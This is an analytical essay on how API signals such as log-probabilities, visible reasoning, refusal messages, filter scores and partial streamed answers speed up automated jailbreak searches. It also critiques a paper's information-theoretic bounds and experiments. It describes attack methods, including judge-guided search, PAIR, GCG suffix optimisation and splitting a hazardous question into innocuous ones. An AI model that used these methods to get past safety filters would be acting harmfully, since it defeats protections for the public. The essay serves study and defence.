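# How Scores, Refusals and Log-Probabilities Help Attackers Search for Jailbreaks

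## What a model service reveals to someone probing it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The companies that run these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for weapon instructions or malicious code, and usually add filters that check inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the forbidden content anyway. Some jailbreaks are tricks that one person thought up and others copied. Attackers find many others by searching, which means sending one attempt after another and using each reply to choose the next. The speed of the search depends on what the replies contain, and the company decides much of that when it designs its service. A company can therefore try to slow attackers down by revealing less. How well that works depends on which information it withholds and whether attackers can reconstruct it from what remains.

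### The search loop

The attacker sends an input, grades the reply, and then either keeps the input as the base for the next attempt or drops it and changes something else. The *target* is the model together with any filters around it. Attackers who automate this loop usually reach the target through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model and receive its replies. Each request is one query, and the *query budget* is the number of queries that the attacker makes or that the provider allows.

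Many attacks involve repeated attempts but no search. An attacker can write a hundred paraphrases of a request beforehand and send them all, so the first reply doesn't affect the second attempt. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) call an attack adaptive if it updates its queries based on the replies, and non-adaptive if it works through a fixed set. Security researchers also use "adaptive attack" for one designed to beat a particular defence, and an attack can be adaptive in one sense but not the other.

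A combination lock shows why the content of the reply matters. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. If it only opens or stays shut, each wrong try rules out one combination, and a thief needs about 5,000 tries on average. Suppose the lock also displays how many dials are right. The thief can then start from any combination and turn the first dial through its other nine digits until the number changes. If the number rises, the new digit is right, and if it falls, the thief turns the dial back to the old digit, which was right. Repeating this for each dial takes at most 37 tries, one to begin with and nine per dial, and about 19 on average.

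A thief needs fifty million tries on average to open the plain lock with eight dials, but at most 73 to open the one with the window, because the window lets the thief solve the dials one at a time. Each extra dial multiplies the work by ten on the plain lock and adds at most nine tries on the other.

A language model differs from a lock in that many different inputs may work, the same input can get different replies, and no display counts the correct words in a half-finished jailbreak. But like the thief, an attacker who can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt can keep partial progress. Kaneko and Baldwin measure how much each query reveals as *leakage*, the mutual information, in bits per query, between what the attacker observes and what the attacker wants to learn.

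Researchers first developed two families of attack on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In a *score-based attack*, a continuous number guides the search. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used only the confidence scores that a classifier returned, nudging a colour value up and down to estimate which way to change the image. A full pass over one 299-by-299 picture would have taken 536,406 queries, so the attack updated a few values at a time. In a *decision-based attack*, the attacker sees only a yes-or-no outcome. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that this can be enough. Its attack started from an image that the classifier already got wrong and moved it towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the classifier was still wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still divides attacks without inside access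 into these two families.

### What the target exposes

The most informative signal comes from a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, rather than through an API. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has them can compute *gradients*, which give the direction and size of the change in the output for any small change in the input. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes optimising an attack with gradients as "straightforward". A company that keeps its weights private already withholds gradients, so its choices concern the less informative signals.

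A service may also reveal *log-probabilities*. A model writes in units of text called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Before each token, it assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of those probabilities. It is zero for a token that is certain to be picked and more negative for less likely tokens. In an example from OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the user says hello. For the first token of the reply, "Hello" has a log-probability of about −0.317 and "Hi" about −1.319, or probabilities of 73% and 27%.

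Suppose the user now changes one word of the greeting and the probability of "Hello" falls from 73% to 70%. The reply will most likely still begin with "Hello", so someone who sees only the text learns almost nothing from that query. With access to the log-probability, they would learn that the change had a small effect, and in which direction.

OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for up to 20 likely tokens at each position if the model supports the feature, and the response format also has a field for the log-probabilities of a refusal message. The API also accepts a *logit bias*, a number between −100 and 100 that the caller adds to a chosen token's score before the model picks a token. Other services return only text. Zhang and colleagues call this the text-only setting, give Anthropic's API as an example, and describe the setting as increasingly common.

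*Visible reasoning* is a newer signal. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may show how the model weighed a request against its rules. Providers differ on whether to hand this over:

- DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a field next to the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.
- OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning back and offers a summary to developers who ask for one, though OpenAI's *Reasoning models* notes that the reply still includes the exact number of reasoning tokens.
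- Anthropic never returns more than a summary, which a different model writes. On its newer models even the summary is absent unless the developer requests it, and some of those models may refuse a request that tries to draw the reasoning out in the answer itself (Anthropic's *Thinking* gives the details).

A service may also reveal some or all of the answer. A *safety classifier* is a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. If it runs while the reply is streaming, it may stop the reply after the user has received some of the text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a response that contains the text so far, a marker that the stop was a refusal, the policy category ("cyber" in the sample) and a one-sentence explanation. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that when one of Google's filters blocks a reply, it clears the content field, so the caller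 gets none of the text.

A *refusal* is any reply in which the target declines the request. When the model itself refuses, Anthropic's API returns the refusal as ordinary text, in the model's own words. An attacker can learn more from a refusal that names the part of the request that caused it, or that offers a milder version, than from a flat no.

The least informative response is a flag that tells the attacker only whether something was blocked. OpenAI's API can report that content is missing because of a content filter, and Google's can report that it blocked a prompt for an unspecified reason.

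A filter can also return much more than a yes or no. In Google's sample of a blocked reply, the "dangerous content" category has a probability score of 0.95422274 and a severity score of 0.43398145, although the same page describes these scores as rounded to one decimal place. Scores like these would show an attacker whether a change to a prompt had brought it closer to passing the filter. On Google's newer models, the configurable filters that produce the scores are off by default, and the API returns no scores while they are off. OpenAI will also return a moderation model's score for each category of harm if the developer turns that option on.

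The order from gradients down to flags is rough. A long partial answer may well help an attacker more than two or three log-probabilities, and experiments would have to show how the signals compare in practice. The signals available also depend on the attacker's access. All of these documents describe what a developer with an API key receives. A member of the public who types into a shop's chatbot sees only what the shop's software displays, which is usually just text.

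### What the attacker computes

The target sends all of these signals except gradients, and the provider can stop sending any of them. Attackers often guide the search with a separate score that they calculate from the reply.

Attackers usually score a target's replies with a *judge*, a model that grades how far each reply fulfils the harmful request. The attacker usually runs the judge on their own hardware or through an account with another company, so the target's provider never sees the score and cannot withhold it. This gives the attacker a numeric score even when the target returns only text.

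Kaneko and Baldwin distinguish the signal the attacker can observe, *Z*, from the property the attacker cares about, *T*, such as whether an attack succeeded. *T* is a fixed function of the reply *Y*, written *T = g(Y)*, so anyone who has the reply and the function can compute it. In their experiments, they kept the test for success the same and varied what the target exposed: the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with reasoning, or all three.

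A provider can influence the judge indirectly, because it controls the text the judge reads. If the target answered every forbidden request with the same sentence, a judge would have to give all those replies the same grade, and the attacker would learn only whether the target had refused. If refusals differ, or if part of an answer gets through before the filter acts, the judge can rank the replies. Switching off log-probabilities therefore does not by itself limit an attacker to decision-based search, because the judge's scores can guide the search much as log-probabilities would have.

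A search guided by second-hand scores may progress less efficiently. Zhang and colleagues describe two stand-ins that attackers use in the text-only setting. One is a judge, another model that scores the attempts. The other is a local surrogate, a model the attacker controls completely, on which the attacker optimises an input in the hope that it will also work on the target. They point out that neither need match the target's real behaviour. For example, a judge could give high marks to a reply that sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful, which would steer the search towards similar replies.

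### Counting success

Researchers also use grading at the end, to report how well an attack worked. The standard figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a reply that the grader counts as harmful. This rate depends heavily on the grader. Zhang and colleagues used 50 requests for their jailbreak tests, so each one moves the rate by two percentage points, and they relied on two language models as judges. Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply under any harmful category. These two tests can give different results, because a reply can be nasty enough to be flagged without answering the request, and a dry, accurate answer might not be flagged.

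The success rate also means little without the query budget. An attack that succeeds on 80% of requests within ten queries is far more serious than one that needs 2,000, the cap Kaneko and Baldwin set. Calls to the attacker's own judge cost money but don't count toward the budget, because they never reach the target. A single call to OpenAI's API can request up to 128 separate replies to the same input, so a limit on calls may be much looser than it looks.

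## Theory: how many queries a given amount of feedback saves

The lock with the window gives a thief more information per try than the plain lock, and information theory can express the difference in bits. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain someone is about an outcome they haven't seen yet. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

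A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. For the same number of options, entropy is lower when some are more likely than others. A yes-or-no event with a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 has only about 0.011. In the second case, a "yes" gives about 10 bits of information but comes only once in a thousand times on average, and a "no" gives almost none.

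A thief who knows nothing about the four-dial lock's combination faces 10,000 equally likely possibilities, or 13.3 bits of uncertainty. On the plain lock, the first try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so its outcome provides about 0.0015 bits of information on average. With the window, the first try shows zero correct dials 66% of the time, one 29% of the time and more than one the remaining 5%. This provides an average of 1.16 bits, nearly 800 times as much.

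Replies from a language model are usually noisier than that. Suppose a company runs one of two filters, A or B, and an attacker considers them equally likely, so the attacker's uncertainty is 1 bit. A test message gets a reply that points to the right filter 90% of the time. After one reply the attacker is 90% sure, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the reply supplied 0.53 bits. This reduction is the *mutual information* between the reply Z and the hidden fact T:

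I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

The last term is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once the attacker has seen Z.

### A proposed minimum

Kaneko and Baldwin use this quantity to say how many queries an attack must take. In their model, the target's reply depends on the input, on a hidden property T and on some randomness, and the attacker may choose each input in the light of all earlier replies. Let I be the most that any single query can reveal about T, and let ε be the probability of failure that the attacker will accept. Their first theorem states that every attacker needs at least

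N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. If the attacker accepts a 1% risk of failure, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64. An attacker who gets 0.01 bits per query would then need at least 664 queries, and one who gets 0.1 bits would need at least 66.

Their second theorem is meant to show that a good attacker can come close to this number. It relies on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester keeps a running total of how strongly the observations favour one hypothesis over the other and stops when the total passes a threshold. For a 1% error, the threshold is odds of 99 to 1. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that this takes about log₂(1/ε)/I queries on average, the same as their minimum.

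A provider could use such a result to set its rate limits, by estimating how many bits each API option gives away and converting the bits into a number of queries. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, presents the theory as a budget in which a provider that discloses I bits per query and allows N queries an hour caps the attacker's progress at N times I bits an hour.

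### The gap in the proof

The minimum is wrong for a yes-or-no T. In the two-filter example, if the reply identifies the filter, it carries 1 bit and the attacker is certain after one query. For a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of 6.64 queries, which rounds up to seven. For a one-in-a-million chance it gives 20, although the attacker still needs only one.

The formula also fails when replies are noisy. If each reply is right 90% of the time, I is 0.53 bits and the formula gives a minimum of 12.5 queries for a 1% error rate. Yet an attacker who sends five queries and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.86% of the time. Wald's test, which should match the formula's minimum, needs only about a third as many queries. Each reply shifts the odds by a factor of nine, so the attacker can stop once one filter leads by three replies. This takes 3.7 queries on average and gives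 the wrong answer about once in 730 cases.

The error sits in one step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin begin with Fano's inequality, a standard result which links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no T it gives

N·I ≥ H(T) − h(ε)

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. This much is sound, at least if I really does cap what each query adds. But H(T) can't exceed 1 bit when T has two values, so the right-hand side can't either. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.92 bits at most. An attacker therefore has to collect a little under one bit, which one clear reply can supply.

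They then observe, correctly, that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε). This doesn't follow, because h(ε) is subtracted. Replacing it with something larger lowers the right-hand side and gives only N·I > H(T) − log₂(1/ε). At ε = 0.01 the right-hand side is 1 − 6.64, which is negative, so the inequality rules out nothing.

There seems to be no published critique of the proof. NeurIPS chose the paper as a Spotlight, according to MBZUAI, and *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound unchanged to an attack on private data. The experiments published alongside the proof, in which attackers needed fewer queries when the estimated leakage was higher, don't depend on the theorem and need to be assessed separately.

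### What can be kept

Fano's inequality does give a useful minimum when T has many possible values. If there are K of them, all equally likely, then

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this version for attacks that try to recover a hidden text, such as the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. For example, a random 20-character access code, with each character drawn from 64 symbols, has 2¹²⁰ possible values, so log₂K is 120. An attacker who accepts a 1% error needs at least 118 bits. A yes-or-no reply gives at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 118 queries.

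The paper then replaces this with its simpler formula, on the grounds that K is large. For a 1% error, the replacement is valid once K exceeds about 210. If K stays fixed while the attacker demands ever more certainty, the replacement eventually fails, because log₂(1/ε) grows without limit while log₂K stays constant. It never applies to jailbreaks as the paper describes them, where T is a flag with two values.

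Even the version for K values needs care with attackers who adapt, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose one of sixteen drawers holds a random 100-bit key, and on each visit a clerk will either name the right drawer or open a drawer of the visitor's choice. Naming the drawer reveals 4 bits. Opening one blindly finds the key one time in sixteen and reveals 6.6 bits on average, which is the highest average for any first request. With that figure, the formula gives a minimum of 16 visits for a 1% error. But a visitor can get the key in two visits by asking for the right drawer and then having it opened, because opening a drawer reveals 100 bits once the visitor knows it holds the key.

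In the final paper, Kaneko and Baldwin avoid this problem in the version with K values by assuming that all replies are independent draws from the same distribution once T is fixed. That assumption rules out an attacker who changes the question. A safer fix is to define I as the most information an attacker could gain from a reply, whatever the attacker already knows. An attacker can never gain more than 1 bit from a yes-or-no reply, so for bare flags the formula holds with I = 1 even if the attacker adapts.

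The result based on Wald's test is sounder, although its proof also contains a mistake. Wald's test progresses at a rate set by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average strength of evidence per observation. Kaneko and Baldwin treat this as equal to the mutual information to within a factor of two. For the 90% replies, the divergence is 2.54 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits, a factor of nearly five. The mistake is harmless because the divergence is never smaller than the mutual information when both hypotheses start out equally likely, so the test finishes sooner than they calculate.

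*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) considers how to tell which of two equally likely sources produced a fixed number of independent observations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different the sources are, and because they are equally likely, it equals the mutual information between one observation and the source. The paper proves that log₂(1/ε) divided by this divergence is always enough observations to keep the error below ε. Kaneko and Baldwin put forward the same expression as a minimum. The proof shows that a competent attacker needs at most this many observations to learn a yes-or-no fact when the observations are independent and repeated.

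The law's general form also holds under certain conditions. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) review the known results in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and a single observation reveals little, the number of observations needed is proportional to log(1/ε) and inversely proportional to the information per observation, up to constant factors. Halving the information then roughly doubles the number of observations. Fano's inequality is too weak to prove the log(1/ε) factor, which needs a different argument. That factor disappears if one possibility has a small starting probability α and the attacker only wants an error several times smaller than α. The number of observations needed is then the starting uncertainty divided by the information per observation. Pensia, Jog and Loh describe this as a loose reading of Fano's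 inequality, and the difficult part of their proof is showing that so few observations suffice.

### Knowing a fact and finding an input

These results all concern an attacker who wants to learn a fixed piece of information, such as a hidden system prompt, which stays the same no matter how often the attacker asks. Jailbreaking, however, is mostly a search for an input that works, and an attacker can have complete information about many failed attempts and still not find such an input.

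Kaneko and Baldwin conflate guessing T correctly with succeeding at the attack. They define failure as an attack that hasn't succeeded after N queries, but their proof bounds the probability that the attacker guesses T incorrectly. If the target refuses, the attacker knows that the attempt failed and so guesses T correctly, but the attack still hasn't succeeded. The confusion is easier to see in an earlier version of the paper, which assumes that each query comes with a fresh pair of Z and T, independent of all the others. Under that assumption, no reply could help with a later attempt, so the attacker would gain nothing by adapting.

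Kaneko and Baldwin's definition of leakage has a related problem. In a jailbreak the attacker can compute T from the text of the reply, so log-probabilities or visible reasoning add no information about T, and I(Z;T) should stay the same. The higher leakage they estimated with these signals must come from something else, perhaps an estimator that misses some of the information in the text. The extra signals may still help an attacker by suggesting something about inputs not yet tried, which the success flag of the current reply doesn't capture.

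As a baseline, suppose an attacker gets no feedback and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The probability that all N attempts fail is 0.999 to the power N, which drops below 10% after 2,302 attempts, below 1% after 4,603 and below 0.1% after 6,905. Each tenfold cut in the risk of failure takes about 2,300 more attempts, so the number of attempts needed grows logarithmically as the acceptable risk shrinks.

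This contradicts another claim in the paper. Its introduction describes a sharp change from about 1/ε queries when almost nothing leaks to log(1/ε) when a little does, and its abstract has the cost falling "from quadratic to logarithmic". MBZUAI repeats the first version as a "phase change". The paper proves neither, and blind guessing already has the logarithmic dependence. (If the task is to identify a hidden fact and replies reveal nothing about it, then no number of queries will do, which isn't 1/ε either.)

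Feedback can change the probability that the next attempt works. If an attacker learns enough to raise that probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of success falls from 4,603 to 459.

A variant of Fano's inequality gives the minimum information an attacker needs. Let the hidden fact be which inputs work on the target and which don't, and let p be the probability that the attacker's best blind guess works. To succeed on a final attempt with probability 1 − ε, the attacker must first collect at least (1 − ε) log₂(1/p) − 1 bits about the hidden fact. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this is 8.9 bits. Information theory alone therefore doesn't rule out an attacker who asks nine perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions and then succeeds. A real attack could take anywhere from about ten queries to several thousand, depending on what questions the attacker can ask.

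### What one bit is worth

The same is true in the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million objects if each question splits the remaining objects roughly in half. A player who instead asks about single objects ("Is it a teapot?") also gets a yes or a no each time, but will usually run out of questions with nearly all of the million objects left.

*From Bits to Mixed-Radix Keys* (2026), a paper about a cipher, proves the matching result for attackers who can only test whole candidates. An attacker who tests one key at a time and learns only whether it is right needs, in the worst case, one query fewer than the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates that is 999 queries, while repeatedly halving the list would take 10. Both methods get yes-or-no answers, but the first answer carries 0.011 bits of information when testing single candidates and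 a full bit when halving the list.

An attacker who sends complete jailbreak attempts to a target that replies only "blocked" or "not blocked" is mostly testing candidates one by one. If one attempt in a thousand gets through, each reply carries about a hundredth of a bit of information, which is why such replies usually help so little. They can be more informative, though, and an attacker who can find inputs that the target blocks about half the time gets nearly 1 bit from each one.

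Active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled, gives a simple case. Suppose 1,000 items are in order, and the label changes from "allowed" to "blocked" at one unknown point. Labelling the items from one end may take 999 labels. A program that asks about the middle item, then about the middle of the half that still contains the change, and so on, needs 10. Kaneko and Baldwin note that the theory of such searches relates the number of queries to the information that accumulates over them.

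The same reasoning helps explain why the decision-based attack by Brendel and colleagues began with an image that the classifier already got wrong. A small step from there might or might not restore the right label, so each reply was informative. If the attack had started from the original picture and tried random small changes, nearly every reply would have been the same. An attacker on a language model would need a comparable starting point, which is harder to find with text because there is no obvious halfway point between two sentences.

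How much an attacker loses when a provider reduces a rich signal to one bit depends on which bit the provider keeps. If a target reveals a yes-or-no fact outright in 1% of its replies and nothing in the rest, each reply carries 0.01 bits on average, and an attacker who sees the replies needs 390 of them to push the risk of a wrong answer below 1%. If the attacker instead sees only a best guess of "yes" or "no" for each reply, chosen by coin toss when the reply reveals nothing, each guess is right 50.5% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 54,000 guesses to reach the same risk. Richter and colleagues analyse the general case, in which every observation is reduced to a single vote. The number of observations that their theorem guarantees to be enough then grows with the square of 1/d instead of with 1/d, where d is the information per observation.

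But a different bit loses nothing. If the flag reports only whether the reply revealed a "yes", the attacker can wait for one and conclude "no" if none comes within 390 replies, the same number needed with full access. Pensia and colleagues prove that something close to this holds in general. The best way of compressing each observation into two values, or any other small number of values, multiplies the number of observations needed by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number needed without compression.

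The provider of a language model chooses what feedback an attacker gets and can deliberately make it less useful, for instance by giving every failure the same message. It can't remove all feedback, because a successful jailbreak has to deliver the forbidden content and the attacker will notice, so every query still reveals one bit, whether it succeeded. A search guided by that bit alone can be very slow, but none of the theory rules it out.

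### Harm from permitted answers

Some attackers never look for a jailbreak. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *security adversaries*, who try to make a model produce a forbidden output, from *inferential adversaries*, who try to learn something forbidden from outputs that are each acceptable. For example, someone planning to defraud elderly people can ask which frauds are common and how to win a person's trust. Both questions have innocent uses, and a model that resisted every jailbreak would still answer them.

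For a security adversary, the score is all or nothing: the model either produced a forbidden output or it didn't. Glukhov and colleagues score an inferential adversary by what the attacker now believes. If the attacker gave the correct forbidden answer a probability of p before the exchange and q after it, the *impermissible information leakage* is

q log(q/p)

A plain log ratio would rate a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Multiplying the log ratio by q, the probability after the rise, gives 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second. The second value should be small, because an attacker with 0.9% confidence in the right answer still knows very little.

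The measure also differs from mutual information because it counts only belief in forbidden answers. If a reply convinces the attacker of something false and harmless, mutual information is high, but Glukhov and colleagues don't count the change in belief because the provider has no reason to object to it.

They tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, keeping only those that a safety classifier flagged. A small model split each question into innocuous ones, put these to a much larger model behind input and output filters, and used the replies to answer the original. The small model gained more this way than with PAIR, a method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. In the earlier version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) report an average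 leakage of 0.95 on the biology questions for one small model, against 0.43 with PAIR. The filter flagged 0.34 exchanges per attack, against 1.15 with PAIR. On chemistry, the same model's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the right option from a short list is also much easier than acting on the knowledge, so these results support the concept but are a weaker guide to the actual danger.

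A provider that wants to stop such attackers has to limit the total information they can learn. Glukhov and colleagues define an *information censorship mechanism* as a system that keeps expected leakage below a set limit for any questions the attacker asks and any of a given set of prior beliefs the attacker might hold. Since an attacker can open a new conversation for every question, the mechanism can't rely on a record of earlier ones. The paper therefore derives a bound on total leakage from a limit on each reply. If each reply leaks at most L, then k replies leak at most k times L, plus a term for the ways in which the replies depend on one another. This term is zero when, for example, all the replies follow from a single fact by fixed rules.

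The theorem covers only questions that the attacker has fixed in advance. An attacker who chooses each question after reading the last reply is like the visitor to the sixteen drawers. To cover that attacker, the limit on how much each reply reveals would have to hold whatever the attacker has come to believe from earlier replies.

The guarantee is expensive, as the 2024 version shows with a simple mechanism. The system returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise a safe message, such as an empty one. To keep the leakage per reply below L, it sets t to L divided by the leakage of the worst possible reply. Suppose a provider wants to hold an attacker to 1 bit over 1,000 queries, and the worst single reply would leak 2 bits. Each reply may then leak 0.001 bits, and t comes to 1 in 2,000. If an empty message is worth nothing to ordinary users, the usefulness of the service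 on those questions drops by the same factor, to 0.05% of what it was. With a cap of ten queries t would be 5%, still hardly a service. (Whether milder forms of randomness can disrupt a search in practice is a different matter, and one for experiments.)

A more general theorem shows that better-designed mechanisms still can't limit leakage without some loss to legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues measure a legitimate user's benefit as they measure the attacker's, by the information gained about the user's question. Under any such mechanism, that benefit can't exceed the sum of the leakage limit, the part of the user's question that knowing the harmful answer would leave open, and whatever the reply does to move an attacker towards permitted answers. A user whose question has nothing to do with the harmful one can therefore still learn a great deal, but a toxicologist who needs to know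 the same dose as a poisoner can't, because the harmful answer would completely answer the toxicologist's question.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the situation to data privacy. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, and researchers identified people by combining the remaining details with other sources. Differential privacy was the response. It adds a controlled amount of noise so that no individual's data has much influence on what gets published. Language models have nothing equivalent yet. To offer a similar guarantee, a provider would have to know the worst leakage over every possible question and every plausible prior belief, and the paper describes the search over combinations of questions as increasingly hard. Withholding log-probabilities or reasoning wouldn't help much, since an inferential adversary works from the ordinary answers the service exists to provide.

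## Controlled comparisons of log-probabilities, visible reasoning and plain text

Researchers can measure how much a signal helps an attacker by running the same attack on the same target several times and changing only what the attacker sees. Few published studies do this for language models, and the two most direct ones seem to disagree. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who saw only text needed about ten times as many queries as attackers who also saw log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that text alone often worked just as well. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study's text-only attackers used the text.

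### Four levels of disclosure

Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini (labelled "GPT-4" in their charts), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They set three tasks. In the first, the attacker tried to jailbreak the model with requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. In the second, the attacker tried to extract a hidden system prompt. In the third, the researchers trained a model to forget certain Wikibooks articles, a process called unlearning, and the attacker tried to recover each article by giving the model only its title. An attack on a prompt or an article succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text reappears in the same order in another.

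Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. The non-adaptive attack paraphrased the request until a version worked. The two adaptive attacks were PAIR, which rewrites the request, and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which appends a string of tokens to the request and improves the string one token at a time.

The adaptive attacks used whatever information was available in each condition. PAIR passed the attacking model the target's answer, plus any visible reasoning and the average log-probability if available. GCG depends on how likely the target is to start accepting the request instead of refusing it. It could read this likelihood from a reply that included log-probabilities, but with text alone it had to send inputs repeatedly and estimate the likelihood from the replies.

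According to the paper's abstract, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw log-probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. These round figures cover all three tasks. The paper's only table lists slopes for how the number of queries changed with the estimated leakage.

Kaneko and Baldwin got the slopes by plotting the number of queries against leakage on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line for each model. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, and a slope of zero means that leakage makes no difference to it. The slopes ran from −0.97 to −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the paraphrasing attack.

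The flat slopes are less informative than they look. An attacker who works through paraphrases without reading the log-probabilities will need the same number of queries whether or not the API returns them, as the paper notes in a footnote. The result confirms the undisputed point that a signal only helps someone who uses it.

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how random the target's replies were. They lowered the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, from 1.0 to 0.3. Separately, they tightened *nucleus sampling*, which restricts the model to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, by lowering that share from 0.95 to 0.5. Attacks took more queries after either change, and the slopes stayed near −1. The paper describes the points as moving "upward in parallel", while MBZUAI describes a shift from right to left, towards lower leakage.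 Lower leakage would account for all the extra queries if the points slid up along the same line. But if the whole line moved up, attackers needed more queries even at the same leakage, so something other than leakage must have slowed them down.

### The price of estimating a number from text

The tenfold gap between text and log-probabilities depends partly on how the attacker compensated for not having log-probabilities. In the greeting example, where a small change lowered the probability of "Hello" from 73% to 70%, an attacker who saw only text would need about 740 replies to each version to have a 90% chance of ranking them correctly.

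The difference is larger at the start of a jailbreak, when the target almost always refuses. Suppose a change to the input raises the chance of an accepting first word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the API reports that word's log-probability, the attacker sees it rise by 2.3 and keeps the change. If the attacker instead collects 1,000 replies to each version, there is a 90% chance that none of the 2,000 replies begins with that word, in which case the attacker can't tell which version is better.

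Kaneko and Baldwin don't report how many replies they drew for each estimate. If they drew ten and counted each as a query, the text-only version of GCG would have needed ten times as many queries for the same number of steps, which matches the gap they found. The experiment would then have measured how many extra queries one method of working without log-probabilities needs, and a better method might have needed fewer.

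The original GCG method uses gradients to shortlist promising tokens, which requires access to the target's weights. The paper describes its version as testing "every candidate token" at each position. Current models have vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens or more, so testing all of them at even one position would take many times the 2,000-query limit. The attack must have used a shortlist, but the paper doesn't explain where it came from. It can't have come from GPT-4o mini's own gradients, which aren't available. If gradients produced it for the open models, those attackers had far more information than any of the four conditions was supposed to allow.

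### Checking the half-bit

According to the paper's conclusion, revealing reasoning or log-probabilities raised leakage by about 0.5 bits per query and cut the median effort for a jailbreak from "thousands of queries to tens". A median in the thousands is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000 queries.

The two claims can also be checked against each other. Let b be the leakage from text alone. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, an extra 0.5 bits cuts queries by a factor of (b + 0.5)/b. For visible reasoning, a thirtyfold cut requires b to be 0.017 bits and a hundredfold cut requires 0.005, so text alone would have leaked almost nothing. The tenfold cut that the abstract attributes to log-probabilities requires b to be 0.056 bits, over three times the value for a thirtyfold cut. Because the text-only condition is the same in both cases, the two signals can't both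 have added about half a bit.

Half a bit is also a lot of information about an event as rare as a successful attack. The leakage here is information about whether the attack succeeded, so it can't exceed the uncertainty about that. If an attack takes 36 queries on average, one reply in 36 is a success, and the uncertainty is 0.18 bits per reply. It reaches 0.5 bits only when at least one reply in nine is a success. So either Kaneko and Baldwin estimated leakage from replies with a much higher proportion of successes than a search lasting a few dozen queries would produce, or their estimate is too high.

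The estimate is open to doubt. It came from a *critic*, a small network trained to tell real pairs of replies and outcomes from mismatched ones. The better the critic does this, the more information the replies must contain about the outcomes. The critic was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that reads at most 512 tokens, far fewer than a long reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 contains. The MBZUAI researchers trained it with three different objectives and took the highest of the three estimates, which they call conservative because each is in theory a lower bound. But estimates from limited data contain errors, and choosing the highest favours upward errors. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are approximations.

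A more basic problem is that quick success can itself raise the measured leakage. Leakage can't exceed the uncertainty about success, which is 0.011 bits per reply when an attack takes 1,000 queries and 0.081 bits when it takes 100. If the critic learned from the attacks' own replies, anything that made an attack faster would also have raised the most leakage the critic could find, even if the attacker had learned no more per query. If measured leakage were always at this limit, the slope would be about −1.2. This is close enough to the paper's −1 that a steep line alone can't show that leakage reduced the number of queries.

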